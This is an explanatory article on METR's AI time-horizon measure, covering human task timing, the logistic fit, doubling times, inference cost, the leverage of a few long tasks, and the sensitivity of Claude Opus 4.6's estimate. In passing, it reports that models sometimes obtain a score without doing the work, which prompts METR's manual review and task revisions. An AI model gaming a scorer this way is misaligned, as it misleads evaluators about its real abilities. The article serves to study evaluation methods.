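# How rare long tasks and the choice of reference models affect estimates of AI progress and inference cost

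## What is measured: task length, time horizon and cost

A time horizon measures how hard a task an AI system can complete, based on how long the task takes a person. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025, and its chart of time horizons against release dates has become one of the best-known summaries of AI progress. Other, less settled estimates cover the cost of the computation a model uses to complete such a task, and how that cost compares with the pay of the person who would otherwise do it.

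### Timing people

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which set out the method, uses a fixed collection of 170 tasks, called a task suite, mostly from software engineering and machine learning. The shortest tasks take seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes just under an hour. Making a tool for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster takes eight hours. METR's first version of the suite is TH1. METR (2026) replaced it in January 2026 with TH1.1, which has 228 tasks, 31 of them at eight hours or more.

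METR measures a task's length by paying professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do it and timing them. The task length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* times. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. In a later clarification for METR, one of the paper's main authors estimated that ordinary averages would make task lengths about 25% longer.

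Task length is itself an estimate, often based on few human attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis from UC Berkeley, puts the typical number at about four per task. For 29% of the TH1.1 tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's figure instead. METR also left failed attempts out of the mean because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But a person giving up after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47%.

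A task's measured length also depends on who does the task. On a small set of fixes to METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code. METR's task lengths are closer to the contractors' times, so they reflect how long a capable newcomer would take rather than someone who already knows the project.

### From success rates to a horizon

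A language model only produces text, so METR connects it to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools such as a command line and feeds the results back to it. Each model attempts each task several times, about eight in the original study and six under the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its horizons. An automatic scorer marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. If a task is scored on a continuous scale, an attempt passes when it reaches a threshold set at human level. People then review suspicious passes, where the model may have obtained the score without doing the work.

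Next comes a logistic regression, which relates the probability of a pass to the logarithm of the task length. A research note from METR gives the formula:

p = σ( β · (log h − log t) ), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here *p* is the probability that the model passes a task, *t* is the task's length, and the logarithms are natural ones. The fit chooses the other two numbers, *h* and *β*, separately for each model, so that the passes and failures METR observed become as probable as possible. The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, the probability of a pass divided by the probability of a failure:

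p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

When the task length *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is 1 for any *β*. Odds of 1 mean a 50% success rate, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope parameter *β* determines how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Doubling the task length halves the odds of success if *β* = 1 and cuts them to a quarter if *β* = 2.

The 80% horizon follows directly. A success rate of 80% means odds of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so (h / t)^β = 4, and solving for *t* gives

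t = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

If a model has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.8, its 80% horizon is 120 × (1/4)^(1/0.8), or about 21 minutes. With a slope of 1, it would be 30 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, which corresponds to slopes between roughly 0.77 and 1.

Both horizons are calculated from the same two numbers, so the 80% horizon is not really a separate measurement. As a result, METR's clarification concedes, if a model begins to pass more of the very hard tasks, the best-fitting curve may become flatter, and the model's 80% horizon may then fall even though the model does no worse on the easier tasks.

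METR groups similar tasks into families of between one and twenty, and in this fit it weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of sixteen tasks therefore has the same total weight as four unrelated tasks. This keeps any one kind of task from dominating the fit just because METR wrote many versions of it.

The formula uses the logarithm of task length because the suite's tasks take from seconds to more than a day. It assumes that each doubling in length, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen, lowers the odds of success by the same factor, which is only roughly true. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve and found that, for AI systems, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but elsewhere rises almost linearly with the logarithm of task length. They estimate that moving from a 3-minute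 to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

A model that succeeds 50% of the time at a given task length may be much more reliable on some tasks of that length than on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a time horizon of a little over two hours. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

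The hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need to complete a task, used as a measure of its difficulty. They are commonly misread as the time a model can work unattended. METR reports that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the models complete. Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR found horizons in mathematics fairly similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the model has to operate a computer by sight.

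### From horizons to a doubling time

Everything so far concerns a single model. To obtain a trend, Kwa and colleagues took the horizons of the leading models and fitted a straight line through their logarithms against release date:

log h = a + b · (release date)

A straight line on a logarithmic scale is exponential growth. If the natural log of the horizon rises by *b* per day, the horizon doubles every (log 2) / *b* days, or about 0.693 / *b*. A slope of 0.00335 per day gives 207 days, the reported doubling time for 2019 to 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The interval comes from bootstrapping, which means drawing a new suite at random from the existing families, tasks and attempts, allowing repeats, then redoing both fits, and repeating this 10,000 times to see how much the doubling time varies. More recent fits give shorter doubling times, such as 131 days for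 models since 2023 on TH1.1.

The long-run line is fitted to all the models and gives a doubling time of 207 days. Using only the first and last models gives about 190 days. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, from February 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, from April 2025. This is a factor of 3,300, or about 11.7 doublings in a little over six years. The second estimate is shorter partly because o3 lies above the long-run line, and a comparison that ended with a weaker model would show slower progress.

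The estimate has two stages. The first estimates each model's horizon from its attempts at the tasks, and the second fits a trend to the models' horizons by release date. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the first stage doesn't use release dates, so METR found the exponential growth in the data rather than building it in. In the second stage, a single number represents each model's hundreds of attempts, and the ordinary least-squares fit doesn't account for how uncertain that number is.

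An error that scales every task length by the same factor changes the horizons but not the doubling time. If METR had overestimated every task length by 50%, every horizon would be 1.5 times too long, every logarithm would be too high by the same constant, and the line would shift upwards with its slope unchanged. A doubling time can therefore be much more certain than the horizons it is calculated from. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, while a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But an error that affects only the newest models does change the slope, and those are the models whose horizons depend on the longest tasks. METR marks TH1.1 measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

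### What an attempt costs

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token takes some computation to process, more in a larger model. The total over an attempt is its inference compute, as opposed to the compute that the developer spent on training the model in the first place. Customers mostly do not see the compute. They see a price per token, usually per million tokens, with a higher price for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. The cost of an attempt is then

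(tokens read × price per token read) + (tokens written × price per token written)

Input tokens can make up a large share of the inference cost, because the model rereads the record of its earlier steps at every step. Many developers discount text that the model has recently processed, so an accurate cost calculation needs to separate new text from repeated text.

Consider an invented attempt at a two-hour task. The model reads 2 million tokens at $3 per million and writes 200,000 at $15 per million, which comes to $6 plus $3, or $9. At $150 an hour, a person would cost $300. The cost ratio, the model's cost divided by the human's pay for the same task, is 3%. The hourly cost, the model's cost divided by the task's length in human hours, is $4.50. (Again the hours are human ones. The model may have finished in twenty minutes.)

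Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer or act, have made it much harder to guess from a task how many tokens it will take. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, names o1, from December 2024, as OpenAI's first reasoning model. Less than a year later, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, wrote that developers now train all major general-purpose models this way, using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. Letting such a model reason for longer, which is called inference scaling, can often raise its success rate on the same task. Two models with the same price per token can therefore differ widely in cost per task.

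A model's success rate also depends on the budget for each attempt. METR stops an attempt when it reaches a token or time limit, and afterwards checks whether the model had enough tokens. With a larger token budget, some failures might become successes, which would raise the measured time horizon without any change in the model.

Records of cost are much poorer than records of success, mainly because cost isn't needed to calculate the time horizon. In the table that Nguyen and Fithian fitted, each row lists the AI system, the task, the attempt number, whether the attempt passed, and the human time, but not the cost. METR has people look for attempts wrongly marked as passes because these change the estimated horizon. Errors in recorded cost don't affect the horizon, so they can easily go unnoticed.

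Cost is also less stable than a pass or fail result, because developers change their prices and different companies may offer the same open model at different rates. METR declines to publish how long models take on its tasks because this varies so much with the inference provider and the set-up. Its infrastructure also breaks down often enough that attempts need restarting, and someone then has to decide whether to count the lost tokens in the cost. Prices also differ from what the computation costs the company that runs it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) values the median OpenAI researcher's use of AI in October 2026 at $2,400 a day, but this figure is based on the list prices an outside customer would pay.

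Tokens are only part of the cost of some tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's attempt to find the budget at which an AI system and a person achieve the same improvement. The test was a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, so the cost had to include the computers used to run each idea. METR based its estimate of the human cost on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates. It arrived at about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or around $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour, and called the figure very uncertain.

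A published doubling time or cost trend thus reduces thousands of attempts to one number, which can be sensitive to the choice of both tasks and models. Removing a handful of tasks may substantially change a time horizon or an average cost. A trend can also depend on which models come first and last, and a cost comparison on which model's prices are used as the standard.

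## Why a few long tasks can dominate an average or a fitted line

The longest tasks in a suite are much longer and cost much more than the rest. There are only a few of them, so an odd result on one may not average out. Because they are also so extreme, a single long task can account for most of a total or for the whole slope of a fitted line.

### Why long tasks are scarce

The main obstacle to adding long tasks is the cost of timing people on them. METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's calculation one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. The attempt would also take four weeks of full-time work, and Lee expects METR to struggle to find experienced programmers because many would have to quit their jobs. One attempt per task isn't really enough either, because people differ a lot in speed and some fail. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour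 tasks would take at least 3,200 hours. That is $160,000 at METR's minimum rate, but specialists cost more, and a more realistic estimate is over $1 million, not including the cost of designing the tasks.

METR can't make up for the shortage of long tasks by stringing short ones together. It counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them in parallel. It considers a long task to be more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who knows what came before.

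Long tasks are also often harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's newest tests, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), include tasks with estimated lengths far beyond those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs themselves and found none of them useful. Scoring by hand takes staff time for every attempt, whereas an automatic scorer can mark a thousand attempts overnight.

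Of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, 31 (14%) take eight hours or more, and the longest take about 30 hours. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. TH1 had 14 such tasks, 6 of them timed with people, so METR more than doubled the number of long tasks while the number with a measured length fell by one. Shorter tasks lack human times much less often. If 29% of the whole suite lacks a valid human time, as Nguyen and Fithian report, that is about 66 tasks. Subtracting the 26 long ones leaves about 40 of the 197 shorter tasks, or one in five, compared with five in six of the long ones.

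Even 31 overstates the independent evidence about long tasks. The suite has only about 80 families of tasks, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains, and a model that can do one task in a family can often do the others. Repeated attempts don't make up for the shortage. Nguyen and Fithian checked how often a model either passed or failed all its attempts at a task. The fitted success rates imply that this would happen about 60% of the time if the attempts were independent, but it happens 83% of the time in METR's data. Eight attempts at one long task therefore tell us much less than one attempt at each of eight different long tasks.

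### Leverage and influence

Statisticians use the word leverage for how strongly a data point's position allows it to pull a fitted line towards itself. For a straight line fitted by least squares to *n* points, a point at position *x* has leverage

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the mean position and the sum runs over all the points. (This *h* has nothing to do with the time horizon, for which the earlier formulas used the same letter.) The leverage is a number between 1/*n* and 1. If the outcome at that point rises by one unit, the fitted line at that position rises by *h* units, so a leverage near 1 means that the line has to pass almost exactly through the point whatever the other points look like. The leverages of all the points add up to 2, because the fit has two numbers to estimate, a slope and an intercept.

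The formula for leverage doesn't include the outcome. A point whose predictor value is far from the others has high leverage even if its outcome falls on the line fitted to the other points, in which case deleting it doesn't change the line. Influence is how much the fit changes when the point is deleted, so it requires an unusual outcome as well as leverage.

Suppose an AI system completes six tasks for which a person would charge $100 an hour. The system costs 5% of the human price on the first five tasks and 50% on the last, which is much longer.

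| Task length (human hours) | Human price | AI cost | Cost ratio | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $25 | $1.25 | 5% | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | $50 | $2.50 | 5% | 0.28 |
| 1 | $100 | $5 | 5% | 0.19 |
| 2 | $200 | $10 | 5% | 0.17 |
| 4 | $400 | $20 | 5% | 0.21 |
| 32 | $3,200 | $1,600 | 50% | 0.73 |

An analyst might estimate how the cost ratio changes with task length by regressing the ratio's base-10 logarithm on the base-2 logarithm of length. The slope is then the change in the ratio's logarithm per doubling of length. The base-2 logarithms of the six lengths in hours are −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 5. Their mean is 0.83, and the squared deviations from the mean sum to 30.83. The 32-hour task is 4.17 above the mean, so its leverage is 1/6 + 4.17²/30.83, or 0.73.

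Five of the outcomes are equal and the sixth is ten times as high, or one unit higher on the base-10 log scale. The slope is 4.17/30.83 = 0.135. Since 10^0.135 is about 1.36, the fitted cost ratio rises by about 36% each time task length doubles. Without the 32-hour task the slope is zero, so the whole trend comes from that task.

The usual checks may not catch this. The standard significance test gives the slope a p-value just under 0.05, which many analysts would report as a significant trend. Looking for the point furthest from the line also fails, because the long task pulls the line towards itself. The line predicts cost ratios of 27% for the 32-hour task and 11% for the four-hour task, when the true values are 50% and 5%. On a logarithmic scale, the four-hour task is further from the line, even though it is an ordinary task.

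The formula for influence corrects for this. If *e* is a point's residual, meaning its vertical distance from the fitted line, then deleting the point lowers the slope by

(x − x̄) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × e / (1 − h)

Dividing the residual by 1 − *h* gives the distance between the point and the line fitted to the other points alone. For the 32-hour task, the residual and 1 − *h* are both 0.27, so the distance is 1, which corresponds to a factor of ten, and the slope falls by the full 0.135.

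If the 32-hour task had cost 5% like the rest, its leverage would still be 0.73, but it would have no influence on the fitted line. If the two-hour task had then cost 50% instead of 5%, that result would be just as unusual as the original one, but the slope would be only 0.005, or about 1% per doubling. The same tenfold excess has 25 times as much effect on the slope at the end of the range as it does near the middle.

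One alternative is to draw a line through every pair of points and take the median of the slopes. Six tasks make 15 pairs. The ten pairs without the 32-hour task have a slope of zero and the five with it have slopes between 0.14 and 0.33, so the median is 0. This is a simple case of robust regression, which limits how much any one point can affect the result. But a slope of zero is not obviously better here, because the ten pairs that produce it contain no information about tasks longer than four hours.

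Taking logarithms helps somewhat. On a scale of plain hours, the 32-hour task would have a leverage of 0.99 and would almost alone determine where its end of the line falls. Adding an 8-hour and a 16-hour task to the six to fill the gap helps more, lowering the longest task's leverage from 0.73 to 0.42. METR's doubling of its stock of long tasks narrowed the confidence intervals of its strongest models for a similar reason, although the least-squares formula doesn't hold exactly for its success curve, which is a logistic fit. A few tasks can still move the horizon of one of these models a long way. In the least-squares line through successive models' horizons, the earliest and latest models have the most leverage.

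Errors in task length also matter, and most of the long tasks in TH1.1 have only estimated lengths. An expert estimated that the last task takes 32 hours. If it really takes a person 64 hours, the human price doubles, the cost ratio drops to 25%, and the slope becomes 22% per doubling. If it takes 16 hours, the AI costs as much as the person and the slope becomes 53%. An error of a factor of two would not be unusual, since ErnestScribbler found a typical spread between people of about a factor of 2.3. The same error in the length of the two-hour task would barely change the slope.

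### Totals and typical ratios

A long task can dominate an average even when no line is fitted, because it is expensive. In the example, the AI system costs $1,639 for all six tasks, and the last task accounts for $1,600 of that, or 98%. People would charge $3,975 for the same work. The ratio of the totals is therefore 41%, even though the AI system costs 5% as much as people on the other five tasks.

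Other summaries of the same six ratios are much lower. Their geometric mean, the sixth root of their product, is 7.3%, and their median is 5%. Without the 32-hour task, all three summaries would be exactly 5%, so they differ only in how much that task affects them.

The ratio of totals suits a buyer who has to pay for all of the work. It equals the average of the tasks' cost ratios weighted by human price, and the 32-hour task has 81% of the weight. This weighting is appropriate if the suite contains the six tasks in the proportions the buyer needs. A firm that does a hundred of each shorter task for every 32-hour one would have a ratio of totals of only 6.8%, with the same AI system and the same prices. So a test suite's ratio of totals describes a real budget only to the extent that the suite's mix of task lengths resembles the buyer's.

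The share of long tasks in METR's suite partly reflects what METR was able to build and check, so there is no particular reason to think it matches the share of long work in the economy. When METR enlarged the suite, most of the change came from adding 73 tasks from an existing collection that had since passed its quality checks, and METR acknowledges that it updated the pool without rigid selection criteria.

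The geometric mean gives the factor by which AI and human costs typically differ, counting a 15-minute task as much as a 32-hour one. It suits a regression on logarithms because the fitted line passes through the geometric mean at the average log length. A tenfold excess on any one of six tasks raises it by a factor of about 1.47, however long the task is. The geometric mean is therefore less sensitive to the long task than the ratio of totals is, but it doesn't show how total spending compares.

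The median most directly tells someone who picks a task from the suite at random what to expect, since at least half of the tasks cost that share of the human price or less. It also does not depend on how expensive the worst case is, so it would still be 5% if the 32-hour task had cost fifty times the human price. This is reassuring to an analyst worried about a corrupted record, but quite misleading to anyone about to commission a 32-hour task.

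Real spending on AI is skewed in a similar way, at least between people. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 a day, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. These two figures imply an average of at least $3,260, because the top tenth of researchers contribute at least $2,300 to it and the next four-tenths at least $960. The choice of summary also affects growth rates. From September to October, the median rose by 62% and the 90th percentile by 105%, and total spending could have grown at yet another rate.

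### When the long task is the signal

High leverage is not a reason to exclude a task. When estimating what AI will cost on week-long projects, the 32-hour task is the only one of the six that is directly relevant. Excluding it would make the estimate more stable, but the estimate would then apply to short tasks.

There is also some evidence that AI's cost advantage does shrink on bigger jobs. In METR's earlier tests, agents often solved small, cheap tasks faster than people but fell behind as budgets grew. That pattern led METR to compare human and AI spending in the model-training contest, as The Decoder describes. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run and estimated that AI was the better value only up to a budget of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. This is one contest with an uncertain human cost, and it measures diminishing returns on a single open-ended problem,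 which isn't quite the same as the cost of completing longer tasks. Still, excluding the most expensive attempts as outliers would have hidden the decline in AI's cost advantage.

A long task can be misleading when its result comes from something other than its length. The AI system may have got stuck in a loop and run up a bill, the instructions may have been unclear, or the human time estimate may have been wrong. METR dropped 15 tasks from TH1 and revised 53 others, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring function had errors, or a model could easily earn the score without doing the work. It changed the human time for 26 of the revised tasks. These faults can also occur in short tasks, where they usually have little effect on the slope, but in a task with a leverage of 0.73 a single fault can create a trend. It therefore makes sense to spend most of the checking effort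 on the few long tasks.

A careful check of one task can establish that its result is sound, but not that it is typical of 32-hour tasks. That requires several such tasks, preferably from different families. Checking one task also doesn't show how costs change between four and 32 hours. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the roughly straight relationship between difficulty and log length, which holds over most of the present range, may not continue for longer tasks, and costs could be just as irregular. In the invented example, the fitted line predicts a cost ratio of 14% at eight hours. If the ratio instead jumps soon after four hours, an eight-hour task would cost 50% of the human price. If it jumps just before 32 hours, the task would cost 5%. The six tasks are compatible with all three possibilities, and a few eight-hour tasks would help considerably in distinguishing them.

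## How few tasks can move one model's time horizon

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. That was twice the estimate for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But Lee points out that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. At 5 hours, the new model would have been no better than GPT-5.2, and at 66 hours, its horizon would have been eleven times as long. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 may be real or a statistical artefact.

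A single task can make a large difference. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. (The 14.5 hours dates from before METR corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026.)

The width of the interval comes from the bootstrap, which redraws the suite at random. With 79 families, any one family is missing from about 37% of the redrawn suites. Only a few long tasks show where Opus 4.6 starts to fail. If a redrawn suite omits several of them, the fitted curve may cross 50% at 40 or 60 hours, because few failures remain to constrain it. Omitting long tasks that the model passed lowers the estimate by less, because its many passes on shorter tasks remain. The upper limit is therefore 5.5 times the estimate, while the estimate is only 2.4 times the lower limit.

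METR (2026) had warned readers in January to take such intervals literally. Its estimate for the previous model, Opus 4.5, was 4 hours 49 minutes, and the researcher who wrote the warning had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are a bit more certain, because models tend to pass and fail the same tasks, so an unlucky selection of tasks affects all of them. Even so, METR sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

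### Leaving out the public tasks

About 15% of the TH1.1 tasks are public, so a developer could have trained a model on them, deliberately or not. To check for this, METR recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks. Most models' horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, some up and some down, but Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

The check removed 34 tasks, including all five from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems in which the model has to optimise something. METR compared Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 on the public tasks that the older model did not always pass:

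| Public task | Opus 4.5 success rate | Opus 4.6 success rate |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: reinforcement learning for a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: programming contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: small-scale scaling law | 25% | 86% |
| RE-Bench: repairing a model's embedding | 50% | 100% |
| Other: symbolic regression, level 2 | 0% | 83% |
| Other: local research question | 0% | 0% |

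METR attributes the 40% gap almost entirely to the four RE-Bench tasks, on which the average success rate rose from 25% to about 97%. Judging by their names, each is the only task in its family, so each would count with full weight in the fit.

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. The model also does unusually well on other optimisation problems. METR therefore thinks that the high scores are legitimate and that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate. If so, 7 hours is the estimate for a suite with fewer of the problems that Opus 4.6 happens to be good at, rather than a correction of the 12-hour estimate. There is no obvious reason why a suite should have five such problems rather than none or ten. Both figures are well within the published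 interval.

### How better results on easy tasks can lower the horizon

METR also changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this could only improve the model's record, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

A few tasks can move the time horizon because the fit penalises surprising failures heavily. METR's fit chooses the curve that makes the observed results most probable, which is equivalent to minimising a total penalty. Each attempt adds −log(*q*) to that penalty, where *q* is the probability the curve assigned to the actual outcome. If the curve predicts a 50% chance of success and the model fails, the attempt adds 0.69. If the curve predicts 99.9%, a failure adds 6.9, or ten times as much.

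The two versions of the data lead to quite different curves. An 80% horizon of about 70 minutes and a 50% horizon of 12 hours imply a slope of about 0.6. With every easy task passed, the horizons of roughly 2 and 9 hours imply a slope of about 0.92. These slopes are approximate, since they come from rounded horizons, but they give the following predictions:

| Task length | Predicted success, actual results (*h* = 12 hours, *β* = 0.6) | Predicted success, all easy tasks passed (*h* = 9 hours, *β* = 0.92) |
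|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 88% |
| 5 hours | 63% | 63% |
| 9 hours | 54% | 50% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 29% |

Opus 4.6 occasionally fails a task that takes a person a minute or less. Each such failure adds a penalty of about 5.8 under the steeper curve and about 4.0 under the shallower one, so a few of them are enough to pull the best fit towards a shallow curve. That curve must also fit the model's results on tasks of several hours, and at five hours the two curves agree almost exactly. Beyond that, the shallower curve falls more slowly and reaches 50% success only at 12 hours. Without the easy failures, the steeper curve fits better, and it reaches 50% at 9 hours.

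More long tasks would limit this effect. The curves differ by 11 percentage points at 24 hours, and enough tasks of that length would show which is more accurate, but TH1.1 has very few. METR found that changing the easy results substantially lowered the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6, probably because its horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks. A weaker model fails many of the longer tasks, and those failures determine where its curve crosses 50%.

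The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had a similar effect. The fitting program had added a penalty proportional to *β*², which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less. Most of the other reasonable curve shapes that METR tried also lowered recent models' horizons, though not beyond the published intervals.

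A horizon at a very high success rate would be even more sensitive to odd failures. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

### Errors in the lengths of the longest tasks

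The task lengths, treated as known so far, contain errors that METR's confidence intervals leave out. METR estimated the size of these errors by comparing different people's completion times on the same task, and by comparing researchers' estimates with the times people later achieved. About 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates are within a factor of four.

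Averaging several human timings gives a more accurate estimate of a task's length. Under METR's model of the errors, the geometric mean of four successful timings has an 80% chance of being within a factor of about 1.65 of the task's true length. But most of the long tasks have only an estimate, with no valid human timings to average. A task estimated at 16 hours could quite plausibly take 4 hours or 64.

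Even if estimates of task length are right on average, the longest ones are likely to be too high. Suppose a suite has 100 tasks that really take 4 hours and 10 that really take 16. If 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, and errors in both directions are equally common, about 10% are more than four times too high. So about 10 of the 4-hour tasks get an estimate above 16 hours, as do about half of the 16-hour tasks, or 5. Two-thirds of the tasks that appear to take more than 16 hours therefore really take 4. The same thing happens whenever someone selects the extreme values in noisy data, since some values are extreme only because of large errors.

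A model that can do 4-hour tasks will pass many of these 15 tasks, and those passes will count in the fit as evidence of a horizon above 16 hours. METR thinks this inflates the 50% horizons of the most capable models. Its rough correction would lower the figure for Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, but METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%. Badly overestimated task lengths probably don't fully explain the long horizons, because some models' horizons stay above 8 hours even when METR treats every longer task as an 8-hour one. The errors made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5.

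Other errors work in the opposite direction. For example, METR excluded people's failed attempts. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger programmers may also have worked on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are, but testing this requires data that METR has not released. It is therefore hard to say whether the published horizons are too high or too low overall. ErnestScribbler also found that including the uncertainty in human times would widen the confidence intervals by 14%, which is modest given how wide they already are.

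### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

The shortage of tasks affected estimates well before models reached the end of the suite. In December 2025 the researcher Shashwat Goel pointed out that the best models' horizons had been between one and four hours that year, a range in which METR's original suite, TH1, had 14 tasks. Passing one or two more of them could noticeably raise a model's horizon. Goel thought 14 tasks were far too few to support the conclusions people were drawing about AI timelines, research priorities and the race between the United States and China.

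Goel's main example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when METR first published its chart. The model's estimated horizon was 59 minutes, but it succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours. A model that passes most tasks of that length should presumably have a 50% horizon longer than an hour.

The reason is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet never passed a task in the next band, from two to four hours. These failures pulled the whole curve below the model's observed success rates on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours. Goel counted only six tasks in the two-to-four-hour band, most of them cybersecurity contests, and suspected that Anthropic had been cautious about training its models in hacking. If so, the 59-minute estimate partly reflected a gap in one subject. Whatever the cause, six tasks are too few to measure the success rate precisely. A model with a 39% chance of passing each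 task would fail all six about one time in twenty, assuming the results are independent.

Goel also argued that the measure is easy to game. METR had published descriptions of the tasks and their approximate lengths, so a developer could train a model on similar ones. Goel did not accuse any company of doing this to improve its position on the chart. The companies have commercial reasons to train on programming, machine learning and cybersecurity anyway, which would raise their models' horizons faster than their abilities elsewhere. METR acknowledges that developers can use any task with an automatic scorer for reinforcement learning, which makes it hard to create scorable tasks that don't overstate how well models do in practice.

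A further objection was that the time horizon may add little to a simple percentage of tasks passed. Goel fixed the slope at 0.7 for every model, used only each model's overall success rate and the lengths of the tasks, and obtained much the same exponential trend. The mathematics of the fit explains why. If *β* is fixed, the best value of *h* is the one for which

Σ w · (s − p) = 0

where the sum runs over all the tasks, *w* is a task's weight, *s* is the model's observed success rate on it and *p* is the success rate that the curve predicts. In other words, the weighted number of predicted passes has to equal the weighted number of observed ones. It makes no difference whether the passes came on short tasks or long ones. METR's usual fit also adjusts the slope, so there it does matter which tasks the model passes, as the experiment with Opus 4.6 showed.

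Later work by Nguyen and Fithian also supports Goel's claim that horizons largely restate overall performance. They used a more elaborate method, estimating each system's general ability from all its results without converting it into human time, and then rescaling the abilities to fit METR's chart. The rescaled abilities were almost identical to METR's horizons. But people can interpret a horizon of two hours more easily than a score of 60% on an unfamiliar suite, which is why METR used human time.

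Some readers of Goel's criticism suspected that the exponential trend was a product of the logistic curve. One reply tested this with a non-parametric estimate, which doesn't assume a particular shape for the curve. For each task length from one minute upwards, it estimated the model's success rate using only tasks of similar length. The lengths at which a true success rate of 50% was statistically possible formed a 95% confidence set for the model's horizon.

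The resulting intervals were wider than METR's, because METR's logistic curve also uses results on much shorter or longer tasks to estimate where the success rate crosses 50%. The overall trend was similar, since an error of 75% or even 150% in one model's horizon doesn't change the slope much on a logarithmic chart that covers a factor of several thousand.

The reply addresses the objection to the curve but not the one to the tasks. If developers concentrate on the kinds of work METR tests, every estimation method will show rapid progress, because the models really are getting better at that work. The reply also doesn't make the estimate for any one model more reliable. If anything, the wider intervals suggest that some of the precision in METR's figures came from assuming a logistic curve.

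### The ceiling at 16 hours

TH1.1 has more long tasks than the suite that Goel criticised, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described it as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do most of its tasks.

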